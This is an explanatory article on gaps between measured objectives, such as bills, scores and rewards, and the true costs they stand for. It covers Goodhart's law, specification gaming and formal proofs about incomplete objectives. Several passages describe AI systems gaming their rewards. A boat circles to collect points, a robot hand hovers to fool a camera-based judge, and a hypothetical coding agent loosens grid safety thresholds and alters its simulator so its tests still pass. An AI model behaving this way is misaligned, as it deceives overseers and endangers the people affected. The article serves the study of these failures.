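# Gaps between a measured billing or performance objective and the true cost it stands for

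## What a bill or a score measures and what it leaves out

People usually judge how cheaply or how well something is done by a number, such as an electricity bill, an exam mark or the points in a computer game. The number covers only part of what they care about, so when a person, a firm or a computer program works to improve it, the number can get better while the thing it stands for gets worse. Economists, management scholars and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have all described this problem, mostly under different names.

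OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way on the track and did not finish the race, the program scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

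The score was also higher than any boat could reach by completing the course in the normal way, so circling was the better way to play under the scoring rules. OpenAI noted more generally that designers often cannot write down exactly what they want, so they use an imperfect number that is easy to measure, which often works well. A single agent in a single game is evidence that a gap can exist between that number and what designers want, and that training can find it, but not evidence of how often either happens.

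### The basic formula and a small bill

The *measured objective* is the number that an optimiser works to improve; many papers call it the proxy. The optimiser may be a training algorithm, a piece of control software or a purchasing manager. The *true cost* is the whole quantity that the designer cares about, and the measured objective stands in for it. The two are related like this:

true cost = measured part + unmeasured part

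An action x has a true cost C(x) = M(x) + U(x), where M(x) is the measured part, such as the bill, and U(x) is the part the measure leaves out. The optimiser minimises only M(x). Switching from one action to another changes the true cost by ΔC = ΔM + ΔU, so a switch that lowers the bill still raises the true cost if ΔU is larger than the saving.

Suppose the manager of a warehouse earns a bonus for keeping the electricity bill low. Grid electricity is priced at €0.20 per kilowatt-hour (kWh), which is also what it truly costs to supply. The warehouse draws 1,000 kWh on an ordinary day. The manager can cut this by 300 kWh by running a diesel generator at €0.40 per kWh, heating with gas for €40, or switching off lights and heaters in empty rooms. The company pays for diesel and gas from another account.

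| What the manager does | Electricity bill (measured) | Fuel (unmeasured) | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €200 | €0 | €200 |
| Runs the diesel generator | €140 | €120 | €260 |
| Heats with gas | €140 | €40 | €180 |
| Switches off what nobody uses | €140 | €0 | €140 |

All three changes cut the bill by €60, so the bill alone can't distinguish them. Diesel makes the company €60 worse off, gas makes it €20 better off, and the off switch saves the full €60. The damage from diesel also grows with *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard the optimiser pursues the measured objective. A manager who ran the whole warehouse on the generator would cut the bill to zero but raise the true cost to €400.

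The *marginal price* is how much one more unit of use changes the bill at a given moment. In the warehouse, it is €0.20 for grid electricity and zero for electricity from the generator, although each unit from the generator costs the company €0.40. Running the generator is therefore an *unpriced region*, meaning a set of states, times or actions in which the true cost can rise without worsening the measured objective.

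An optimiser can lower the bill while raising the true cost even when no price is zero. Suppose it moves one unit of use from a place where the marginal price is p₁ and the true marginal cost is c₁ to a place where they are p₂ and c₂. The bill changes by p₂ − p₁ and the true cost by c₂ − c₁. If p₂ is below p₁ and c₂ is above c₁, the move lowers the bill but raises the true cost. This can happen whenever the prices rank the two places in the opposite order from the costs.

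When the two quantities have no common unit, as with points in a game and finishing a race, a designer can still compare how they rank outcomes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines a misspecified reward as one that does not preserve the true objective's order of preference. The CoastRunners score fits this definition because it ranks circling above finishing, while OpenAI wanted the reverse.

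### Four kinds of omission

What a measured objective leaves out can be:

- **A quantity.** An electricity bill does not include the water that a cooling system evaporates.
- **A time.** Percentile billing, which charges for network traffic on a high percentile of its measured rates, leaves the busiest intervals free.
- **A range of levels.** A demand charge depends on a customer's highest power draw in the billing period, so after a peak of 500 kilowatts (kW) a later draw of 480 kW adds nothing to it.
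- **A party.** The owner of a diesel generator pays for the fuel, and the neighbours breathe the exhaust.

These gaps can overlap. Cooling water, for example, is missing from the electricity bill, and in a dry district other users of the same supply also bear part of its cost. But the gaps differ in how much an optimiser has to know to exploit them. An omitted quantity always has a marginal price of zero, so an optimiser is likely to find it by crude trial and error. A controller has to know or predict which intervals will be free before it can use them. It has to keep track of the past peak to use the range below it, because the 480 kW that costs nothing extra on the 20th of the month might have set the charge on the 2nd. An optimiser needs no knowledge at all to exploit costs that fall on other parties, and a firm can leave these out even if it keeps perfect records of its own spending,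 including water and fuel.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "negative side effects" for costs that fall outside an AI system's task. In its example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase in its path. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to everything else in it, so even a tiny gain on the task can outweigh any amount of breakage. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but there may be too many such things to list. The paper also notes that side effects are themselves a stand-in for what matters, which is harm to others (economists call this a negative externality). There is no reason to prevent a side effect that everyone likes.

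### Exploitation and the intended response

Tariffs exist partly to change what people do. If electricity is more expensive at six in the evening and a household runs its washing machine at midnight instead, the household pays less because its use has become cheaper to supply. The tariff is meant to produce such savings, and they are not a fault, however clever or surprising the method. Exploitation occurs when the measured objective improves but the true cost stays the same or rises.

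A price of zero can be accurate. Carrying extra traffic on a network link that is half empty at night costs almost nothing, so a free night rate matches the true marginal cost. An unpriced region exists only where the true cost can rise while the price stays at zero, and finding one requires some knowledge of the cost as well as the tariff.

Surprise is a poor guide for the same reason. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare two unexpected solutions. A robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. The second solution is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished human experts and helped AlphaGo win the game. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions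 on a spectrum and write that they have no objective way to distinguish between them. They consider the flipped block a good sign for someone who only wants to test a learning algorithm, since the algorithm found a new way to meet the specified objective.

For many bills, the missing part can be metered. Adding the diesel to the electricity, for example, shows whether the total went up. A second measurement that nobody uses for payment or training is called a *held-out measure*. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) built this idea into a set of small test environments, in which the agent receives a visible reward and researchers judge it by a separate performance function that it never sees. The problem is harder when the designer never had more than a rough idea of the goal, because then nobody can say what the second measurement should be.

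### Reinforcement learning

Much of the experimental evidence on exploitation comes from *reinforcement learning*, which trains a program by trial and error. In the notation of Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the program observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r. Its policy, π, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time, and a discount factor γ usually makes later rewards count somewhat less. For a battery in an office building, the state might be the hour, the charge in the battery and the building's current draw. The action is to charge, discharge or wait, and the reward is the negative of the bill. The trained policy is a *learned controller*, as opposed to rules an engineer wrote by hand.

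The true cost is not part of that loop unless the designer includes it. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a software bug that lets an agent collect enormous reward. To the agent, the bug is part of how the environment works, and using it is a strategy like any other. Better learning algorithms do not solve this problem. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss, so the poorer one can end up closer to what the designer intended.

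CoastRunners also illustrates a more specific mistake. Winning a race is a rare event for a beginner, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping. Krakovna and colleagues class the boat's targets as shaping rewards. Some shaping is harmless. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) restates a result that Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. Let φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and pay the agent an extra

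F(s, a, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

for each step from state s to state s′. The best policy is then the same as it was without the extra reward. The reason is easiest to see with γ = 1. The payments along a path cancel in pairs, leaving φ at the end minus φ at the start. A boat that comes back to the state it started from has therefore earned nothing for the lap. The targets in CoastRunners do not have this form, because they pay again on every lap, and so the best policy changed from racing to circling.

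### Where the terms come from

Goodhart's law is the oldest of the common terms. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a former Chief Adviser to the Bank of England. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to it to his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", written for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) states the law as holding that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. Steele stresses that the regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions of the period in which the data were gathered. The original case was money, and McIntyre (2000) repeats the usual explanation that financial institutions can easily invent new types of asset. If a government restricts the kind of money that it counts, banks can offer something similar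 that it does not count.

Also in 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". One of his examples is universities that hope for good teaching but promote people for their research. They reward the wrong thing from the outset, so the problem doesn't depend on a statistical regularity. This makes the example closer to the CoastRunners case than Goodhart's money supply example is. In a 1997 article about the auditing of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, following Keith Hoskin, gave Goodhart's law its popular form, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

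*Reward hacking* became a standard research topic in AI with the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. They treat Goodhart's law as one of six sources of it. Their example is an office robot whose success at cleaning normally goes up in step with the bleach it uses. If the designer rewards bleach use, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. The other sources are:

- goals that the agent can observe only in part (a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes)
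- systems so complicated that some loophole is likely
- rewards that rely on learned, abstract concepts
- feedback loops, in which part of the objective reinforces itself
- the fact that every reward is computed by some physical device, with which an agent might tamper

The term *specification gaming* spread through a public list of cases, *Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018), which had about 30 entries when it was posted in April 2018. By April 2020 the list had grown to around 60, and an article that year by Krakovna and colleagues supplied the usual definition: behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The list contains cases that people noticed and sent in, so it shows how varied specification gaming is but not how often it occurs.

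Goodhart's law describes what happens to the relationship between two quantities under pressure. Specification gaming is a kind of behaviour that people also engage in, as when a student copies homework. Reward hacking is specification gaming by a system trained or selected on a reward, where the reward rises and the true objective falls or stays unmet. These definitions refer to the designer's intention and don't require the system to intend anything. In its summary of the literature, *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) attributes the gap to the proxy rather than to the optimiser's intent.

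Usage of the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" still varies. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a newer collection of cases, treats them as synonyms and sorts the cases by whether the designer would have to fix the reward or an environment with bugs and missing constraints. It acknowledges that this boundary is fuzzy, since the reward and the environment together make up the task. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) instead uses "reward hacking" for what a model learns during training and "specification gaming at deployment" for what it does later, when a user gives it a flawed task. The two can occur separately, because a model may pick up a habit under one reward and show it on tasks that offer no reward.

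*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes moving effort toward whatever the evaluator checks from making the evaluator worse at checking. It calls the latter the Campbell regime, after the social scientist Donald Campbell, who warned at about the same time as Goodhart that indicators become corrupt when decisions depend on them. The warehouse manager with the diesel generator doesn't tamper with the electricity meter, so that case belongs on the Goodhart side. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot hand that is closer to the Campbell regime. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera, which made the person judging the video believe it had succeeded.

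## Proofs about objectives that omit part of what matters

An incomplete objective makes damage possible but not certain. The warehouse manager, for example, could cut the electricity bill in ways that helped the company as well as in one that hurt it. A few theorists have looked for conditions that guarantee damage. Most of their proofs are short, and people disagree mainly about whether the assumptions hold in any real situation.

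### Why unmentioned attributes end at their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the state of the world by L numbers, which they call attributes. A human designer cares about all of them. The machine that acts for the designer, "the robot", receives an objective that rises with J of them, where J is smaller than L, and ignores the rest. The ignored ones are the unmentioned attributes. The model has four more parts:

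- True utility U rises whenever any attribute rises. A cost enters with a minus sign, so the attribute in the warehouse would be diesel saved and not diesel burnt.
- A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states s are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so having more of anything uses up resources.
- Each attribute has a lower bound, below which it cannot fall.
- The robot changes the state gradually, never breaks the constraint, and in the long run brings its objective as high as the constraint allows.

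By Theorem 1, if the robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there. Suppose instead that some unmentioned attribute is still above its bound. Lowering it slightly leaves the objective unchanged but frees resources. Because C is continuous, the robot can use those resources to slightly increase an attribute that the objective counts. This raises the objective, so the robot had not reached its best state.

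*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* uses the economic theory of workers with several tasks to reach a similar conclusion, that an optimised agent puts too little effort into whatever its evaluation does not cover.

### A worked example with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the page has limited space, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

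The website starts with a neutral ranking, such as a chronological one, that is good for diversity and well-being. Take (1, 1, 7, 7) as the starting point and zero as every lower bound. If the robot raises the two rewarded attributes together and takes the resources equally from the other two, it passes through these states:

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Objective (first two) | True utility (all four) |
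|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises with each row of the table, while utility rises from 16 to 20 and then falls below its starting value. The last step is the worst tradeoff, since it adds 0.14 to the objective but lowers utility by almost 1.9.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point with a ratio that they call sensitivity, which is the utility an attribute adds per unit of resources it uses:

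sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

In this example, the sensitivity equals 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so moving resources to the first pair helps. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are 0.1 and no trade helps. Beyond that point, the robot takes resources from where they do more good.

The choice of rewarded attributes also matters. If the designers had rewarded diversity and well-being at (1, 1, 7, 7), utility would have fallen from the first step. The paper proves that rewarding the most sensitive attributes raises utility for a while if the robot wastes nothing. A wasteful robot might lower utility even at the first step, because it could destroy a lot of diversity for a little revenue and still raise its objective.

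### The condition for unlimited loss

In the example the loss stops at 14.1. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which it has no limit. Ignoring the lower bounds, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least u must be *compact* for every utility level u. Such a set is compact if it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u.

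By the theorem, this condition holds if and only if every incomplete objective can do unlimited damage. More exactly, for every objective that omits an attribute and every level u, full optimisation ends at or below u once the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough.

The argument from compactness to damage uses the same swap. Compactness guarantees that, among the possible states worth at least u, one has the highest objective value. Lowering an unmentioned attribute further from there, if its bound allows, frees resources for a rewarded one and raises the objective above its value in any state worth at least u. A robot that maximises the objective must therefore end up in a state worth less than u.

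The website example shows utility rising and then falling, but it cannot show unlimited loss, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as meeting the conditions of Theorem 2. The model requires the constraint to increase with every attribute, but the example's constraint squares the attributes, so this holds only when they are all positive. Lowering diversity from 0 to −3, for example, would use resources instead of freeing them.

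Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a case is compact if each attribute's sensitivity never increases and shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, each unit of every attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and U and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute. Referees for NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, called the last condition "an incredibly strong assumption". It excludes attributes that are useful only together, such as a server and the cooling that keeps it running. The main theorems do not need this condition, but at least Theorem 2 needs utility to rise with every attribute, which the referees list among the paper's unjustified assumptions.

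### Two objections to compactness

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for harm because it is too weak in one respect and too strong in another.

It is too weak because Theorem 2 only says what would happen if the lower bounds were low enough. Neth's example has two attributes, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. Utility is x + y, neither attribute can fall below zero, and resources limit them by

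2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best possible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a utility of 6.64. If the objective is x alone, maximising it drives y to zero and x to about 4.25, so utility ends at about 4.25. That is a loss from a start at (3, 3), where utility is 6, but a gain from a start at (2, 2), where it is 4. The gain occurs even though the set is compact and the optimiser has done exactly what Theorem 1 predicts, because y cannot fall below zero. If y could fall to −10, x would rise only to 4.32 and utility would end near −5.7. The ten-unit drop in y would add less than a tenth of a unit to x.

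Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes every utility function that is bounded below, meaning there is a limit to how bad things can get. If no state is worth less than some number m, then every state that satisfies the resource constraint is worth at least m. Once the lower bounds are set aside, these states extend downwards without end, so the set of them is not compact. Neth replaces x + y in the example with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks all states as before, and maximising x still leads to the same corner, but Theorem 2 no longer applies. Since the condition can fail when only the utility scale changes, it does not seem to be what makes the objective harmful.

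Driving an unmentioned attribute to its minimum can even maximise utility. In another of Neth's examples, x + y can be at most 5, utility is x + 2y and the objective is y alone. With lower bounds of zero, the optimiser ends at (0, 5), which has a utility of 10. This is the highest possible utility, because y adds twice as much as x for the same resources. Theorem 1 holds here, and optimising the incomplete objective loses no utility.

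### Balance

Neth therefore looks for a condition that says directly when it is bad to have the unmentioned attributes at their minimum, and proposes two.

*Minimal Balance* holds if every state with the highest possible utility has at least one unmentioned attribute above its minimum. By Theorem 1, the optimiser's final state has every unmentioned attribute at its minimum, so it cannot be one of the best states. In the happiness and beauty example, the best state has y at 3.32, so Minimal Balance holds and maximising x falls short of the optimum from any starting point. The final state can still be better than the starting point, as it is from (2, 2).

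*Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned attribute starts above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Full optimisation must then leave utility lower than it was at the start. With y at zero, utility can be at most 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where utility is 6, and fails at (2, 2), where it is 4. Both results are correct, whereas compactness gave the same result for both points.

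Actual Balance is a sufficient condition for harm but not a necessary one. On the website, a state with no community well-being can still be worth up to 17.3 if the other three attributes share the resources equally. The start at (1, 1, 7, 7) is worth only 16, so it doesn't meet the condition, yet optimising from there still lowers the value to 14.1. The condition is based on states where one unmentioned attribute is at its minimum, while Theorem 1 shows that optimisation drives them all there together.

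Both conditions also require less information about utility than compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states rank. They can therefore apply to a boat race as well as to an electricity bill, where the true cost is measured in euros.

Neth defines two measures of the damage for cases where utility does have a meaningful scale. *Ideal proxy loss* is the utility of the best possible state minus the utility of the state the optimiser reaches. *Actual proxy loss* uses the starting state in place of the best possible one. If the manager in the warehouse table chooses diesel, the true cost is €260 a day, against €140 for the best option and €200 for doing nothing, so the ideal loss is €120 a day and the actual loss is €60. The ideal loss is also the most it would be worth paying to measure and pursue the true cost, so a fuel meter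 would be worth buying at €5 a day but not at €150.

These results, like those of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, establish where optimisation ends in the long run but not how quickly it gets there. Neth notes that any claim about speed would need further assumptions about the path optimisation takes.

### Objectives that contain everything and still fail

An objective can also be wrong without leaving an attribute out. Neth mentions objectives that contain every attribute but combine them too simply, for example by weighting them equally when they deserve different weights. Others measure something the designer does not value but that usually accompanies what the designer wants. Theorem 1 covers this second kind because its proof never uses the true utility.

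*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives that pass an accuracy test before they are used. The simplest setting has finitely many states, each with a value from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best). The test allows the agent's values to differ from the human ones in at most a fraction β of the states. An objective is *catastrophic* if optimising it ever harder brings the expected human value down to that of the worst state, whatever optimisation method the agent uses.

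In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Each train can go straight or turn. An unnecessary turn causes a delay, and if both trains turn, they collide.

| Train 1 | Train 2 | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Straight | Turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Turns | Straight | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Turns | Turns (crash) | 0.0 | 1.0 |

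The agent is right about three of the four states, but it will choose the fourth, the crash. The paper describes a standard optimiser that makes the probability of each state proportional to its initial probability times e^(kg), where g is the agent's value for the state and k is the optimisation pressure. If all four states start out equally likely, the probability of the crash is 25 percent at k = 0, 31 percent at k = 1, 70 percent at k = 10 and over 99 percent at k = 50. The expected human value at these values of k is 0.50, 0.49, 0.26 and less than 0.01, so the error hardly matters under weak pressure.

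Cross and colleagues prove that if humans rate no state as a perfect 1, a catastrophic objective can pass the test whenever β is at least 1/N, where N is the number of states. The proof copies the human values and changes only the worst state's value, to 1. Because one wrong state is enough, only a test that allows no errors excludes every catastrophe. Ten switches have 1,024 states, and an agent that rates 99.9 percent of them correctly can still prefer the worst. The test can allow more errors if humans rate some states as perfect, because a catastrophic objective then has to get all of those wrong too.

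When states vary continuously, no accuracy short of perfection rules out a catastrophic objective. For any tolerance a designer sets, some objective will match human values within it almost everywhere and still have a thin spike in value at the worst state. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that such an objective is not particularly natural. They prove that catastrophic objectives exist but do not address how likely training is to produce one, which would require a probability distribution over objectives.

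*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a less contrived error. An agent can either pursue a valuable final goal or stay at an intermediate goal on the way. The final goal carries a large reward M, but an agent that pursues it then spends a very long time in an ordinary state, so its average reward is low. If the objective gives a reward of even M/20 for the intermediate goal, staying there permanently yields a higher average. The targets in CoastRunners had much the same effect on the boat.

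The result of Cross and colleagues most relevant to bills concerns objectives that rise with every attribute humans care about but trade them off at different rates than humans would. If there are limits on how large or small the attributes can be, optimising such an objective always leads to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where nothing can improve without something else getting worse. However, at least one such objective leads to the worst point on the frontier. For example, an agent that runs a restaurant may have an objective that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet still serve as many meals as possible and leave nobody satisfied.

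Under Neth's constraint, 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, we can calculate how low a weight must be before it has no effect. Let the objective be x + wy, where the correct weight w is 1. For any w below 1/19, the optimiser ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0, exactly as if the objective had left y out. At w = 1/4 it ends at (4, 2), which is worth 6 out of a possible 6.64, so in this example a quarter of the correct weight is enough to achieve most of the value.

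### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask how much information an objective must contain to be safe. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them, much as an electricity bill depends only on the meter reading. The designer fixes the objective in advance. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected score.

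They define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. An agent that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes is useless but harmless, like a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, which falls over and stays there. An agent that knows its environment perfectly and pursues an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world into something of no value to anyone. The paper sets a safety threshold V† between the values of these two outcomes and calls anything below it catastrophic. If the objective keeps the expected result at or above the threshold, it must carry at least

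(1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

bits of information about what the designer really wants. Here V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when a capable agent pursues the best arbitrary goal. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. The number p is the greatest chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face.

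The factor 1/p is there because the designer does not know which outcomes will be achievable. The agent may be unable to reach a particular safe outcome, so the objective has to work as a contingency plan that ranks a safe outcome above the unsafe ones whichever set of outcomes is achievable. If each outcome has a one in a million chance of being achievable, the plan needs about a million entries.

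Whether the bound is prohibitive depends on the numbers. With a threshold of 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 at 0.01 and p at one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than a third of a megabyte. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single safe outcome for an agent that maintains a company's software might take terabytes, and that the plan might need millions or billions of them. Their figures are guesses meant to convey scale.

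The proof also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that knows one blackout is bad can infer nothing about the next. The paper acknowledges this limitation and proves a second version in which outcomes fall into groups with the same reward, so the agent can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. It argues that the bound would probably remain very large, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable or unachievable together. The paper leaves a more realistic account of generalisation to future work, and such an account could change the result a good deal.

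Their example is a hypothetical coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. The agent is scored on the number of power outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of outages, and modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. The grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent could not have done this, because it would have struggled to get a single code change accepted.

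That is also why limiting an agent's capability can help. Marklund and colleagues add a penalty to their perfect optimiser for straying from the harmless default policies. A parameter λ sets the objective's weight relative to the penalty, so a larger λ means more optimisation pressure. They prove that, however few bits the designer conveys, some combination of objective and λ gives a better result than the default, provided that some default policies sometimes turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Similarly, in the website example, a robot that stopped at (5, 5, 5, 5) would have delivered the best possible result from an objective that eventually leads to a loss. But the theorem establishes only that a good combination exists. A designer cannot use it to work out where to stop, or to conclude that an objective already in use has a safe setting that beats the default.

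### Which assumptions a tariff meets

A tariff fits some of these assumptions well. It omits part of the true cost, and the supplier normally sets it before customers decide how to respond. Customers make that decision using knowledge of their own equipment that the supplier lacks. The tariff also stays fixed for at least a billing period, as the theorems require of an objective, though the supplier may revise it later.

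The assumption that the objective improves with every measured attribute holds for a flat price per kilowatt-hour, because each unit saved lowers the bill. It fails where using less saves nothing, as with a demand charge when usage is below the month's peak so far, or percentile billing during the busiest intervals. The swap in the proof of Theorem 1 fails in these cases because the freed resources can't lower the bill, so the theorem gives no reason to expect anyone to burn diesel at those times.

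The flat stretches can still be unsafe, because customers benefit from using electricity, for example by charging a fleet of vans faster. If the objective is that benefit minus the bill, it rises with every extra unit in the free range but omits the strain on the grid. Theorem 1 then suggests that the customer will use as much of the free range as the equipment allows.

The constraint fits the warehouse less well. In the model, making an unmentioned attribute worse always frees something that can improve the objective. In the warehouse, this is true only until the generator supplies all 1,000 kWh. The bill is then zero, and burning more diesel cannot lower it. The true cost stops rising at €400, twice the cost of doing nothing, and with a smaller generator it would stop at a lower figure. Such physical limits apply to most of what a tariff leaves out, so Neth's point about lower bounds matters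 more in practice than the unlimited losses of Theorem 2.

Actual Balance is easier to check, and it can hold for one omission from a bill but fail for another. Running the generator at full output costs €400 in fuel alone, more than the €200 cost of doing nothing, so the condition holds for diesel and full optimisation of the bill must do harm. If the warehouse instead has no generator and can only switch its heating to gas, which replaces at most 300 kWh, the true cost at that maximum is €180. The condition then fails, and a manager who cares only about the electricity bill saves the company money.

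All the harm results also assume that the optimiser pursues only the objective, and pursues it as far as possible. The manager's bonus depends on the electricity bill, but an owner who also pays for the diesel would leave the generator off. An owner is more likely to ignore costs that fall on other people, such as the effects of the exhaust. Few customers have the time or staff to reduce even their own bill as far as possible. A learned controller rewarded only for lowering the bill comes closer to the robot in the model, though its training is also finite.

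The independence assumption of Marklund and colleagues fits worst of all. A unit of electricity from the generator costs about the same in fuel from day to day, whatever else is happening in the warehouse. One line in the manager's bonus scheme, charging €0.40 per unit, would cover all those states, as long as whoever writes the scheme knows about the generator and can meter it.

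## Theory of when an optimiser uses the gap

The proofs above mostly concern an optimiser that pursues a measured objective as far as it can. Real optimisers vary. An employee may also care about the rest of the job, and a training run may stop halfway. Economists and computer scientists have worked out how such differences affect whether an optimiser uses a gap and how much the designer loses as a result.

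### Paying for one of two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who wants several things from one worker. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. A teacher's time and attention are limited, so each extra hour on basic skills makes an hour on anything else more tiring. A bonus for test scores therefore makes the other work harder on the teacher, even though the pay for that work hasn't changed.

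Suppose a teacher who gets no bonus spends four hours a week on basic skills and four on reasoning. An hour of basic skills is worth €3 to the school and an hour of reasoning €6, but the school can pay a bonus only for basic skills. Let the teacher's personal cost of t₁ hours of basic skills and t₂ hours of reasoning be ½(t₁² + t₂² + t₁t₂) − 6(t₁ + t₂), where the last term represents enjoyment of the work. For each €1 of hourly bonus, the teacher then spends 80 minutes more a week on basic skills and 40 minutes less on reasoning.

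| Hourly bonus | Basic skills | Reasoning | Value to the school | Teacher's extra effort cost | Value minus extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 4 h | 4 h | €36 | €0 | €36 |
| €1 | 5⅓ h | 3⅓ h | €36 | €0.67 | €35.33 |
| €3 | 8 h | 2 h | €36 | €6 | €30 |

The bonus makes the teacher work longer, and the school gains nothing. The best bonus here is zero, although the school can measure basic skills perfectly and values them. When measurement is exact, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus is

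best bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much an hour on one task raises the cost of a further hour on the other, and C₂₂ is how much an hour on the unmeasured task raises its own further cost. In the example the ratio is ½, so the best bonus is 3 − 6/2 = 0. If reasoning were worth €4 an hour, the best bonus would be €1, still only a third of what basic skills are worth. If the tasks helped each other, C₁₂ would be negative and the best bonus would exceed €3.

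In a stricter version of the model, a customer can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not their care and courtesy. If the contractor finds an hour's attention equally demanding wherever it goes, any reward for punctuality leads them to put all their attention there. If a job done without care is also worthless, the best contract is a fixed fee, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this is why home remodelling contracts rarely include incentives for finishing on time. Commercial building contracts often do, because the buyers can specify and check quality.

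A fixed fee works in this model because people do some work without an incentive and don't mind how they divide it. A controller trained only on a reward does no such unprompted work, so without the reward nothing makes it do the job. The closest equivalent is the penalty that Marklund and colleagues add for straying from harmless default policies, since the defaults supply the behaviour that the reward does not.

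The paper's other remedies keep the strong incentive. An employer can split the job, paying one worker a bonus for the measurable tasks and another a fixed wage for the rest. Or the worker can own whatever the measure leaves out. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically received no incentive pay, while franchisees running similar restaurants paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales. The franchisees also bore any loss in the long-term value of the business, so they had less reason to run it down for quick sales.

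### Distortion as an angle

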